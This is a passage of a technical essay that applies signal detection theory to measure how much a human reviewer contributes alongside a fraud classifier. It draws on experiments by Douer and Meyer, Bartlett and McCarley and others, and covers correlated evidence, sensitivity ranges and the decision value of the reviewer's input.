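An analyst should calculate the share for each reviewer separately and then average the results. If a colleague has a share of 10%, the average for the two is 39%. Pooling their logs gives 45%, which is too high because the formula treats differences between the two people as variation in one person's behaviour. Short logs cause a smaller error in the other direction. With only 50 decisions, the label seems by chance to predict the actions slightly better than it does, which makes the share one or two percentage points too low.

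### Finding the cause of a gap

To find out why the employee's share is too high, the bank needs the true states of the payments, including an audited sample of those without an alert. It can then treat her decisions after each label as a separate detection test.

Among payments labelled "signal", she stopped 1,123 of 1,390 frauds and 144 of 544 honest payments. These rates give a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.63. (On a scale where honest payments are centred at 0, the threshold is −z(F), with F as the false-alarm rate.) Among payments labelled "noise", she stopped 239 of 610 frauds and 282 of 7,456 honest payments, which again gives a d′ of 1.5 but a threshold of 1.78. Her two thresholds are therefore 1.15 apart. The best distance is

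ln(LR_"signal" / LR_"noise") / d′_human = ln(10.2 / 0.33) / 1.5 = 2.29

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of a label. The base rate and the payoffs move both thresholds equally and cancel out, so the bank can check how much weight she gives the label without knowing how much she fears a missed fraud.

The pair's effective sensitivity is the d′ calculated from the final decisions, whichever label the classifier gave. She stopped 68% of all frauds and 5.3% of all honest payments, so the effective sensitivity is 2.08. With ideal thresholds, it would be 2.26.

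The same three measurements for four imaginary reviewers, all with an underlying d′ of 1.5, look like this:

| Reviewer | Distance between thresholds | d′ after "signal" and after "noise" | Action share | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines the evidence ideally | 2.29 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 42% | 2.26 |
| Moves her thresholds half as far as she should | 1.15 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 68% | 2.08 |
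| Moves them twice as far as she should | 4.58 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 10% | 2.08 |
| Uses ideal thresholds but answers one payment in ten at random | 1.65 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 61% | 1.86 |

The reviewer who gives the label too little weight has a share of 68% and the one who gives it too much has a share of 10%, yet they perform equally well. A share far from the calculated value therefore indicates that something is wrong, but a higher share is no better than a lower one.

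The inattentive reviewer's d′ after each label is well below the 1.5 she achieved when tested alone. Her random answers also bring her apparent thresholds closer together, so someone who looked only at the distance between them would mistake her inattention for distrust of the classifier. Explaining the classifier's record to her would not help much, but shorter shifts might.

A quick estimate of the best possible effective sensitivity comes from *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*:

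√(d′²_human + d′²_classifier − 0.3 × d′_human × d′_classifier)

The last term accounts for the information lost when the classifier gives only a yes-or-no label. The formula gives 2.31 for the bank, slightly above 2.26, because it assumes that the designers chose the classifier's threshold to suit the pair. Douer and Meyer reprint the formula with both sensitivities in the last term squared. That version gives 1.88 for the bank, which can't be the best possible result, since the employee could reach 2.0 by copying the classifier. The results in their paper match the correct version, with 3.0 listed for two observers with a d′ of 2.3, where the misprinted formula would give 1.5.

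### Judging rectangles with red and green advice

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer than intact ones. A small square showed the classifier's verdict, red for "defective" and green for "intact". Participants earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. The rectangle changed position between trials so that nobody could mark a threshold by holding a finger to the screen.

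Half of the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half 2.3. Everyone worked with two classifiers, one with a d′ of 1 and one with 2.3, for 50 trials each after the practice block. Both classifiers used the threshold that was best for the students' own payoffs. These were the averages:

| Human's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Calculated share | Measured share | Best effective sensitivity | Measured effective sensitivity | Best threshold distance | Measured threshold distance |
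|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The measured share fell when the classifier was better and rose when the human was better, as the model predicts. The classifier's sensitivity had a much larger effect than the human's.

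The largest discrepancy is in the second row, where weak observers had a strong classifier. They should have followed it almost every time, but their share was 46%, nearly four times the calculated value. Their effective sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. For an unbiased observer, these sensitivities correspond to about 84% and 87% correct. The 46% share is therefore poor evidence of meaningful human control, because the participants' input made the results worse.

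The threshold distance explains almost all of this share. Someone with a d′ of 1 who placed her thresholds 2.0 apart, evenly around the midpoint, and made no other mistakes would have a share of 47% and an effective sensitivity of 2.1. The threshold distance therefore also explains most of the lost performance.

In the other three rows they account for very little of it. Observers with a d′ of 2.3 and a weak classifier had exactly the right threshold distance but still fell short of the best effective sensitivity. The rest of the loss probably came from misjudged lengths, lapses of attention and thresholds that drifted during the block. An action share can therefore be close to its calculated value (here 85% against 87%) even when the decisions are noticeably worse than the model assumes.

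### A classifier built for other priorities

The second experiment tested the prediction that people should rely less on a good classifier if its designers had different priorities. Thirty students with a d′ of 1 worked with two classifiers, both with a d′ of 2.3. One had the same threshold as before. The other had a threshold so low that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones. Its red light was right only about half the time, but its green light was right 99% of the time.

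Douer and Meyer measured shares of 43% with the matching threshold and 85% with the low one, compared with calculated shares of 12% and 73%. Participants relied less on the classifier with the low threshold, as they should according to the model, but their share with the matching threshold was again excessive. The calculated 73% confirms that Douer and Meyer used the correct formula for the share, because the version misprinted in their paper would give 48%.

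With the low threshold, the participants came close to the ideal after a red light but not after a green one. After red, their own threshold was −0.1, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the ideal was −0.4. After green it should have been 4.6, which means accepting practically everything, but it was only 0.6. At that threshold an observer rejects about one in seven of the intact items that the classifier has correctly passed. The distance between the two thresholds was 0.7 instead of 5.0, which looks like a much worse failure than the gap between 85% and 73%. Douer and Meyer regard the smaller gap in the share as an advantage of that measure, since it weights each label by its frequency and green appeared in only a fifth of trials. They are right when the aim is to describe average behaviour, but a manager who wants to correct the behaviour needs the two thresholds, because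 they show which light the inspectors distrust.

This experiment also shows a limit of effective sensitivity. An ideal participant working with the low-threshold classifier would reach an effective sensitivity of only 1.4, far below the classifier's 2.3, but would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 61% for someone who always followed the classifier's light. The classifier's d′ of 2.3 describes how well it could separate the items at a sensible threshold. An effective sensitivity below the classifier's own therefore indicates bad decisions only if the classifier's threshold suits the task, as it did in the first experiment.

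Across the six conditions of both experiments, the calculated and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the model both prescribes and predicts behaviour. But a correlation shows only that the averages lie close to a straight line. The line through these six has a slope of 0.58, and a calculated share of zero would correspond to a measured share of 37%. The model ranked the conditions well, but it predicted the share itself poorly wherever the classifier was much better than the human.

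### Benchmarks for combining advice

Bartlett and McCarley compared people with seven strategies for combining two judgments, five of which work with yes-or-no advice. Applied to the bank, those five give the following results:

| Strategy | What the employee does | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent criterion | Uses the best threshold after each label | 2.26 |
| Either one | Stops the payment if she or the classifier judges it fraudulent | 2.14 |
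| Best decides | Always follows the better observer, here the classifier | 2.00 |
| Probability matching | Follows the classifier in 88% of disagreements, because it is right 88% of the time | 1.94 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 1.74 |

The employee in the log, at 2.08, is between the second and third strategies. The remaining two strategies need the classifier's numerical score. She could reach 2.5 by giving her evidence and the score their proper weights, or 2.47 by weighting them equally.

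In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, just over a hundred people decided whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. Their aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, a figure given in the instructions. The aid raised their d′ by about half a unit in each experiment, but on average they still performed worse than if they had always followed it. Their results were closest to probability matching.

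Probability matching roughly predicts how well people performed, but that doesn't show that they used it. It also predicts much larger shifts in their answers after each verdict from the aid than actually occurred. The method people used is still unknown.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the aid added a rating of signal strength than when it gave only a verdict. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) also reports similar performance however the aid presented its advice. A bank therefore shouldn't expect to gain the extra information in a full score just by displaying the score.

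Results from other tasks are similar. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that aided performance was closest to the least efficient strategies it tested. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2020) reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together, so a general weakness at combining two opinions doesn't fully explain the inefficiency.

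People waste more of an aid's advice as the advice improves. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people came close to the best possible performance when the aid was barely better than chance, but fell far short when it was highly reliable. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants. Performance was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people most needed the help.

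I don't think the good results with poor aids show that people judge poor aids well. Someone who ignores a nearly useless aid does almost as well as someone who makes the best use of it, so almost any behaviour short of obedience will look efficient. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* reviews earlier experiments in which people kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the true state. A simpler explanation for both findings is that people adjust to the quality of advice, but not enough. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, replacing the weak classifier with the strong one should have increased the distance between the weaker participants' thresholds from 1.6 to 3.9, but it increased only from 1.2 to 2.0.

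Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, concluding that participants overestimated their abilities compared with those of the accurate classifier. The questionnaire results don't fit this explanation well. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weaker participants rated their own ability to tell the items apart at 4.5, while all participants rated the accurate classifier at 5.4 on average. The weaker participants seem to have known that the classifier was better, but not how rarely they should overrule it. If so, telling reviewers how often their past overrulings were right will help more than telling them that the classifier is excellent.

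All these experiments used short tasks with little at stake, and participants in Douer and Meyer's and Bartlett and McCarley's experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right. A fraud reviewer may wait months to find out, or never find out. A bank has to measure the size of the gap for itself.

### How people judge their own contribution

Asking people how much they contributed would be easier than measuring their share. After using each classifier, Douer and Meyer's participants rated how far they had used its advice, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. In the first experiment, the weaker participants rated their own contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. The stronger participants gave ratings of 4.9 and 3.9. Across the six conditions, the ratings correlated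 closely with the measured shares, at 0.94.

The agreement is less impressive in the second experiment. Douer and Meyer report that the standardised ratings and measured shares were identical, but the experiment had only two conditions, and standardising two pairs of averages always makes the pairs identical if both are in the same order.

People also seem to have relied more on inference than observation to judge their contribution. Ratings of the classifier's quality explained more of the link between the conditions and the self-ratings than the participants' measured shares did. If reviewers mainly reason that a good system leaves them little to do, they will misjudge their contribution when a good system is badly set up or when they overrule it too often.

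Investigators and managers judge from the outside, and Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested whether this makes a difference. Thirty students did the rectangle task with a d′ of 1, and each had a partner who sat behind and watched everything, including the outcomes. The actors' measured shares were 81% with the weak classifier and 49% with the strong one, against calculated shares of 69% and 12%. (Calculating from the actors' pooled response rates would give 87% and 61%, which shows how much pooling can distort the measure.)

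Both groups recognised that the actors contributed less when the classifier was strong, but the observers saw a smaller difference. The actors' ratings of their own contribution fell from 4.5 to 2.5, while the observers' ratings of the actors fell from 4.2 to 3.1. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers take too little account of the system's abilities, which fits the harsh judgments of the dairy's managers. However, a rating of 3.1 cannot be converted into a percentage and checked. An observer also had some reason to credit the actors with a considerable part in the results, because the actors overruled about 15% of the strong classifier's labels, while an ideal participant would have overruled fewer than 2%.

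The bias is clearer with the weak classifier, because it and the actors had the same sensitivity. The actors rated its ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3. Observers who saw this classifier first rated it higher than the actor, at 5.0 compared with 4.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Douer and Meyer suggest that these observers blamed the actors for the many errors.

People may blame the human more than the classifier even when both contribute equally. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI system that had made the same decision. They also gave the system's developer a strong causal role, which reduced what they attributed to the user. Investigators who consider only the employee and the classifier may therefore hold the employee more responsible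 than they would if they also considered who set the classifier's threshold.

### Supervising a classifier and taking its advice

Douer and Meyer's model gives an operator who must authorise each action the same share as one who may only abort it. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested with 400 participants whether the way a system presents its role matters in practice. Some participants made the decisions themselves with the automation's advice, while others supervised automation that made the decisions. The supervisors tended to contribute less to the outcome. Saad and Meyer adapted the theoretical model to account for the automation's role, and the participants' behaviour generally agreed with the adapted model.

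One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task shared with others. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based selection of job applicants, suggests it as a cause of overreliance on automated advice, since people may unconsciously delegate responsibility to a system as they do to a colleague. Effort could also explain the result, if letting a decision stand takes less work than making one.

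A bank that measures its reviewers' share while the classifier advises them can't assume the share will stay the same once the classifier blocks payments automatically and the reviewers can only release them. Whether a lower share would do harm depends on how the reviewers used the advice before. Those who overruled an excellent classifier too often, like the weaker students in the rectangle task, might make better decisions as supervisors. Those who already followed the label too closely would use even less of what they know about their customers.

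## Testing the assumptions and correcting for their failure

The calculated shares assume that, among payments of the same true state, the employee's evidence is unrelated to the classifier's label (conditional independence). They also assume that her observations follow two equally wide bell curves, one for each true state, that the bank knows the base rate, and that she knows the classifier's error rates. The label must not change how she examines a payment, and none of these conditions may change over time (stationarity). Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stationarity and full knowledge of both parties, and they recommend recalculating the share with different inputs. Conditional independence needs the most attention, because it often fails and its failure can nearly halve the human's share.

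### Why the human and the classifier make the same mistakes

Two observers who look at the same image tend to find the same cases difficult. A tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for a radiologist and for an algorithm, while a conspicuous one is easy for both. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, measured the correlation between radiologists' assessments and AI scores in three sets of mammograms, separately for cases with and without cancer:

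| Source of the mammograms | Correlation without cancer | Correlation with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Emory University | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Karolinska University Hospital | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Radboud University (one radiologist) | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The Emory and Karolinska figures are rough because the radiologists there gave only coarse ratings or yes-or-no decisions, which tend to make the correlation of the underlying evidence look lower than it is. In all three sets, a model that assumed independence fit the results less well than models that used the measured correlations.

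The higher correlation among cancers is to be expected if signals vary in visibility. Suppose 30% of frauds are subtle, and both the employee and the classifier have a d′ one unit lower for these than for the rest. This alone produces a correlation of about 0.17 among frauds and none among honest payments. Visibility may have many causes, though. Mastrianni and colleagues divided the Karolinska patients into four bands of breast density, and the correlation among cancers was between 0.60 and 0.67 in every band.

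Training is another cause, because a classifier that learned from reviewers' past verdicts will have learned some of their mistakes too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already reflects the key test results, and so counts them again.

The same verdicts can also conceal the problem. If the bank labels a payment fraudulent because a reviewer once said it was, a mistake that the classifier shares with the reviewers counts as a correct answer. The true states in a test should therefore come from other sources, such as customers' reports and audits. Mastrianni and colleagues' datasets relied on biopsies for cancers and on later examinations or records for the other cases.

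### Testing for correlation within each true state

The bank already has the material for a test, because the employee judged 100 frauds and 100 honest payments with the labels hidden. It only has to run the classifier on the same payments and compare the two sets of answers, first among the frauds and then among the honest payments. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) defines a suitable statistic for each true state:

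Γ = proportion both judge correctly − (proportion the first judges correctly × proportion the second judges correctly)

Under conditional independence, Γ is zero apart from sampling error. Suppose that, out of 100 frauds, the employee caught 77 and the classifier caught 70. If they were independent, they would both catch about 54. If they both caught 60, Γ is 0.06, which in the Gaussian model implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their underlying evidence. Independent observers would produce a Γ this large in fewer than one test in a hundred.

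The honest payments are less informative because the classifier raises only about seven false alarms among them. If the employee and the classifier were independent, she would share one or two of these by chance. With a correlation of 0.5 she would share about four, but independent observers would also share that many about one time in twenty.

A test of this size would usually miss a correlation of 0.2, so a statistically insignificant result does not establish independence. The bank can roughly halve the uncertainty by correlating the employee's ratings with the classifier's scores instead of comparing yes-or-no answers.

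Pooling frauds and honest payments would invalidate the test, because the employee and the classifier are both more accurate on honest payments. At her usual unaided threshold, the employee correctly identifies 92% of honest payments and 54% of frauds, while the classifier correctly identifies 93% and 70%. Across all payments, the correlation between their correctness would be 0.12 even if their evidence were conditionally independent.

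This complicates the results of *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which compared people with four multimodal language models at detecting synthetic images. Across 999 images, human correctness correlated at only 0.26–0.34 with each model's correctness, while the models correlated at 0.66–0.84 with one another. These figures suggest that a person would add more to one of these models than a second model would. But they pool real and synthetic images, so they don't estimate the correlation within either class.

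### What correlation leaves for the human to add

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate for a classifier that shows its full score. Let x_C be the classifier's reading and x_H the employee's observation, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation among payments of the same true state. Part of her observation is predictable from the classifier's reading. Subtracting that part leaves

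r = x_H − ρx_C

Within each true state, r is uncorrelated with x_C, and since both are Gaussian they are also independent. The average of r differs between frauds and honest payments by d′_H − ρd′_C, and its variance is 1 − ρ². Its squared sensitivity is therefore

(d′_H − ρd′_C)² / (1 − ρ²)

This is the amount the human adds to the classifier's d′_C², because squared sensitivities add for independent observations. When ρ = 0, this equals her full d′_H², as before.

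With sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0 and a correlation of 0.5, she adds (1.5 − 1.0)²/0.75, or 0.33, instead of 2.25. The joint sensitivity is √4.33, or 2.08. The last column below repeats the calculation in bits for a classifier that shows only a label:

| Correlation ρ | Joint d′ with the full score | Human's part of the squared d′ | Human's share of the bits with a label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 36% | 35% |
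| 0.3 | 2.21 | 18% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 0% | 13% |

At a correlation of 0.75, the reviewer adds no information to the full score, but she still adds some to the label because her observation contains some of the information that the label discards. A bank that wants to know whether its reviewers contribute anything new should therefore measure what they add to the score, even if they see only the label.

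These figures assume the same correlation in both states. If the correlation is 0.5 among frauds and zero among honest payments, which is closer to the pattern in the mammograms, her share with a label is 30% instead of 20%. An analyst can use a separate correlation for each state in the numerical calculation, or use Guo and colleagues' fitted models, which don't need one.

Correlation also changes the results for single decisions. For the renovating customer, a correlation of 0.5 in both states raises the combined probability of fraud from 8% to 18%. Letting the payment through is still correct, but the employee's share under Douer and Meyer's formula falls from 79% to 63%.

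Correlation can improve performance in some arrangements. Suppose the bank released all unflagged payments without review, so that it stopped a payment only when both the classifier and the reviewer flagged it. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that this "rule-out" arrangement performs better as the correlation among signals (here, frauds) rises, and worse as the correlation among noise cases (legitimate payments) rises. When the correlation among frauds is high, the classifier seldom releases a fraud that the reviewer would have caught.

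### Why the joint sensitivity rises again

Under the formula, the employee's contribution rises again as the correlation increases above 0.75. The joint sensitivity is 2.12 at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.38 at 0.95. This seems wrong, since her evidence is becoming more like the classifier's.

This happens because d′_H − ρd′_C has become negative. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the classifier's reading is 2.0. If the payment is honest, this reading is unusually high, and her observation should also be high, at about 1.8. If the payment is a fraud, the reading is average, and her observation should be about 1.5. A lower observation from her is therefore evidence of fraud. Her observation is now useful mainly as a measure of the noise she shares with the classifier, which the analyst can subtract. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* describes a similar effect, in which noise common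 to every location in a scene cancels out when the observer compares locations.

The rise occurs only when the two sensitivities differ. For two equally good observers, the formula's value falls steadily as their correlation increases, reaching zero at a correlation of 1. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* reports the same result for combinations of classifiers.

Whether such a high correlation can occur depends on its cause. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats each observer's evidence as a set of separate cues, some of which both observers have. In this model, the correlation can't exceed the ratio of the weaker observer's sensitivity to the stronger one's, here 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. At that limit the classifier has every cue the employee has, so she has nothing to add. A higher correlation would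 require a shared disturbance that isn't evidence, such as a fault in the data both receive. An analyst who finds a correlation above 0.75 should first suspect an error in the estimates. A rule that counts a reviewer's suspicion in a customer's favour needs strong support from new cases before anyone uses it.

The cue model also suggests that the employee can add more information by reporting only evidence the classifier doesn't use. At a correlation of 0.5, her cues have a squared sensitivity of 2.25, of which 1.5 comes from cues the classifier also uses. If she reports one overall impression, she adds 0.33 to the classifier's squared sensitivity, because nobody can tell which part of her impression is new. If she knows which data the classifier uses and reports only her other evidence, she adds the remaining 0.75, and the joint sensitivity rises from 2.08 to 2.18.

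Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap in an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before seeing an AI's answer. About 13% of the evidence from Llama-3.1-8b, a small model, duplicated what people already had, compared with about 7% for GPT-4o. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so an estimate from one task is a poor guide to another. The correlation equals the overlap multiplied by d′_C/d′_H, so it rises if the classifier improves while the overlap stays the same. The bank should therefore repeat the test after every upgrade.

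If the employee is unaware of the overlap, she will count shared evidence twice, which changes her actions as well as her information. People are sometimes aware of it. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, observers of pairs of stars allowed for the correlation within each pair almost correctly. Kong and colleagues' participants also took some account of the overlap, but the data were insufficient to determine how much.

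### When a gain is guaranteed

The formula requires both sensitivities, but one of them may be uncertain in practice. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of gaining from a second source whose quality she doesn't know exactly. In their model, she knows how good her own predictions are and how closely they resemble an AI's, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They look for a rule that uses the AI and performs better than she does alone under every possibility she considers realistic.

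Such a rule exists if the AI has at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors have a zero or negative correlation with hers. With positively correlated errors, it exists only if

γ < δ × Var(human prediction | truth) / Var(human prediction)

where γ is the largest covariance of the errors she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. The fraction is the part of the variation in her predictions that is error. The more the errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the person must be. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the gain then comes from the person's weakness. Without uncertainty about quality, any new information in the AI's prediction would be enough.

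The condition is exact for predictions scored by squared error. For yes-or-no decisions, Byun and Wilder prove that it is sufficient to guarantee a rule that never does worse than the person alone. If non-negatively dependent errors are excluded, a similar guarantee for squared error holds without assuming normal distributions, as long as both sources' predictions tend to rise with the true value.

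For the bank, the roles are reversed, because it knows the classifier's record better than the employee's. The condition is then that d′_H − ρd′_C is positive for every plausible value of d′_H. The employee's d′ could be as low as 1.1 and the classifier's is 2.0, so the correlation must be below 1.1/2.0, or 0.55. If the correlation is higher, the bank can't be sure whether a suspicious observation from the employee should raise or lower the probability of fraud indicated by the classifier's score.

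Byun and Wilder also measured error correlations between people and GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the models' errors less like people's, such as asking for contrarian reasoning. The correlation changed from positive to negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task.

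The error correlation of 0.96 may overstate how similar the forecasters are. If two forecasters always give probabilities near 50%, both are far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so their errors are highly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, which rescaling reduced to 0.15, so poor scaling probably explains part of the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect.

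### Curves of unequal width

If the employee's confidence ratings don't give the same d′ at every boundary, the analyst can plot z(H) against z(F) to find out why. Two Gaussian curves of equal width produce a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.8 means the fraud curve is 1.25 times as wide as the honest one, and a bend in the line means the curves are not both Gaussian.

If the fraud curve is 1.25 times as wide and the employee's AUC is unchanged, her observation of −1.5 has a likelihood ratio of 0.093 instead of 0.034, because the wider curve puts more frauds among the innocent-looking payments. The combined probability for the renovating customer rises from 8% to 19%, and her share falls from 79% to 65%. Below an observation of about −3, the probability of fraud rises as the observation falls.

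Her average share of the information rises only from 35% to 37%, because weaker evidence at the low end and stronger evidence at the high end nearly balance over many payments. The shape of the curves therefore matters mainly when investigating a single decision, and investigators can avoid the assumption by taking the likelihood ratio from her rating record.

When both the correlation and the shapes of the distributions need correcting, an analyst can model them separately with a copula, a function that joins two distributions of any shape with a chosen dependence. Mastrianni and colleagues tried three kinds of copula, and all agreed well with the radiologists' results. In their data, allowing for the correlation mattered more than the choice of copula.

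### An unknown or shifting base rate

If the proportion of frauds falls from 20% to 10%, the employee's average share of the information rises only from 35% to 37%, and her calculated action share stays at 42%. The information she adds falls from 0.134 to 0.086 bits, but the classifier's contribution falls by almost the same proportion.

The change has a larger effect on which decisions are right. An alert now means a 53% chance of fraud instead of 72%. If her own observation is 0, which is typical of an honest customer, the combined probability of fraud is now 27% instead of 45%, so she should release a payment that she would previously have been right to stop.

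The bank can watch for such a change without investigating every payment, because the frequency of alerts depends on the base rate:

p = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If alerts fall from 19.3% to 13.1% of payments, the estimated fraud rate is (0.131 − 0.068)/(0.695 − 0.068), or 10%. This estimate assumes that the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates are unchanged. New methods of fraud that escape the classifier would also reduce alerts, so the bank should check the estimate against its random audit.

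### A human who doesn't know the classifier's error rates

The calculated action share assumes that the employee knows how likely fraud is with and without an alert. The simplest test is to ask her how many of 100 payments with an alert are frauds, and how many of 100 without one. The correct answers are about 72 and 8.

If she thinks only half of the alerts are frauds, and adjusts her estimate for the other payments to keep the base rate at 20%, she will put her two thresholds too close together. Her action share then rises from 42% to 65%, even if she calculates perfectly from her false belief. If she thinks 90% of alerts are frauds, her action share falls to 18%. The employee's log shows 68%, so not knowing the error rates could account for most of the gap between 42% and 68%.

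*Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports that participants based their decisions on how accurate they believed an aid was, which was not necessarily its actual accuracy. An analyst should therefore calculate the share twice, once with the classifier's true error rates and once with the rates the employee believes. The difference shows how much of the gap could be removed by better information about the classifier.

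### A display that changes what the human looks at

So far, we have assumed that the employee examines every payment in the same way, whatever its label. In practice, a screen that highlights suspicious features may draw her attention to evidence she would have missed, or distract her from evidence elsewhere. If a payment is labelled "noise", she may not examine it at all.

To test for this, the bank can hide the label on a random sample of payments and compare her d′ on those payments with her d′ after each label. If conditional independence holds, all three d′ values should be equal. A change in her threshold alone is not a problem, since the label is supposed to change it. Similarly, Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to recall a larger proportion of the patients they see if an AI has already removed the low-risk ones.

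The classifier labels most payments "noise", so the employee adds much less information if she is less attentive after that label. If her d′ falls to 0.5 after "noise" and stays at 1.5 after an alert, the information she adds drops from 0.134 to about 0.06 bits per payment, and her share drops from 35% to about 20%. The unaided test can't detect this loss of attention, so the bank should use the d′ from aided work in its calculation.

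### Fatigue, drift and the "Responsibility Cliff"

A d′ measured in the morning may not apply at the end of a shift. Saad and Meyer allow for such changes in their dynamic model. It measures the automation's influence by causation strength, which is how much a cause affects an outcome. They apply the model to a choice between two categories.

Saad and Meyer find that automation needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but even excellent automation is unlikely to change a highly sensitive person's original position. Major influence requires particular combinations of the two sensitivities. Near such a combination, a small loss of human sensitivity from fatigue can sharply increase the automation's influence and reduce the human's causal responsibility. Saad and Meyer call this the "Responsibility Cliff".

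The effect on the static action share is similar but smaller. If the classifier's d′ is 3.0 and the employee's d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0, her calculated share falls from 12% to 2%. An average over the whole shift would hide the hours when she contributes almost nothing.

It is less certain how steep the cliff is in practice. In *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events*, participants mostly made up their minds in the first stage of an event. People who commit early may resist the classifier even when a rational person in their condition would defer to it.

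The bank can add payments with known answers to the normal workload and estimate d′ by hour of the shift and by month. It should check the classifier's hit rate over the same periods, because fraudsters adapt. Analyzing each period separately also makes the independence test more reliable. If a new kind of fraud makes both the employee and the classifier worse for several months, pooling the whole year will produce a correlation between their evidence on frauds, even if that evidence was independent within each month.

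### Reporting the share as a range

The table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the employee's share of the information, which is 35% in the original example:

| Assumption | Values tried | Human's share |
|---|---|---|
| Her sensitivity | 1.1 to 1.9 | 24% to 45% |
| Correlation in both states | 0 to 0.5 | 35% to 20% |
| Correlation among frauds only | 0 to 0.5 | 35% to 30% |
| Her sensitivity after "noise" | 1.5 to 0.5 | 35% to 20% |
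| Width of the fraud curve | 1 to 1.25 | 35% to 37% |
| Base rate | 20% to 10% | 35% to 37% |

Assumptions can fail together. With a sensitivity of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 8%. A bank that has not measured the correlation should therefore report a share of 35% under independence, with a range from 8% to 45%. The range isn't a 95% interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the correlations. Its low end also assumes that the reviewer examines unflagged payments as carefully as flagged ones.

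For the inquiry into the renovating customer, the single-decision share ranges from 63% to 82% when the correlation, the width of the fraud curve and the base rate change one at a time. The combined probability of fraud ranges from 4% to 19%, well below the 40% cut-off, so the conclusion that she was right to release the payment is more secure than any figure for her share.

The base rate and the shape of the curves contribute little to the range for the average share, so the bank should focus on testing reviewers. One larger test that hides the labels and records ratings and the classifier's scores would narrow the estimates of a reviewer's sensitivity and the correlation. Another sample with the labels visible would show whether she still looks properly after seeing the label "noise".

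## Measuring what the human's information is worth in better decisions

To judge whether a reviewer is worth her salary, the bank needs to know her decision value, the gain in expected payoff that her observation brings. Knowing her exact share of the information would not be enough. Decision value has the same units as fraud losses and review costs, so the bank can compare them directly.

### From bits to points

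With the running example's payoffs, a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F give an expected payoff per payment, in points, of

0.2 × [10H − 20(1 − H)] + 0.8 × [10(1 − F) − 10F] = 4 + 6H − 16F

With no information, the best policy is to let everything through, which earns 4 points. The rates calculated earlier give the other payoffs:

| Source of the decision | Frauds stopped | Honest payments stopped | Expected payoff | Gain |
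|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0% | 4.00 | |
| Employee alone | 54% | 8.0% | 5.95 | 1.95 |
| Classifier alone | 69.5% | 6.8% | 7.08 | 3.08 |
| Both | 74% | 5.3% | 7.59 | 3.59 |

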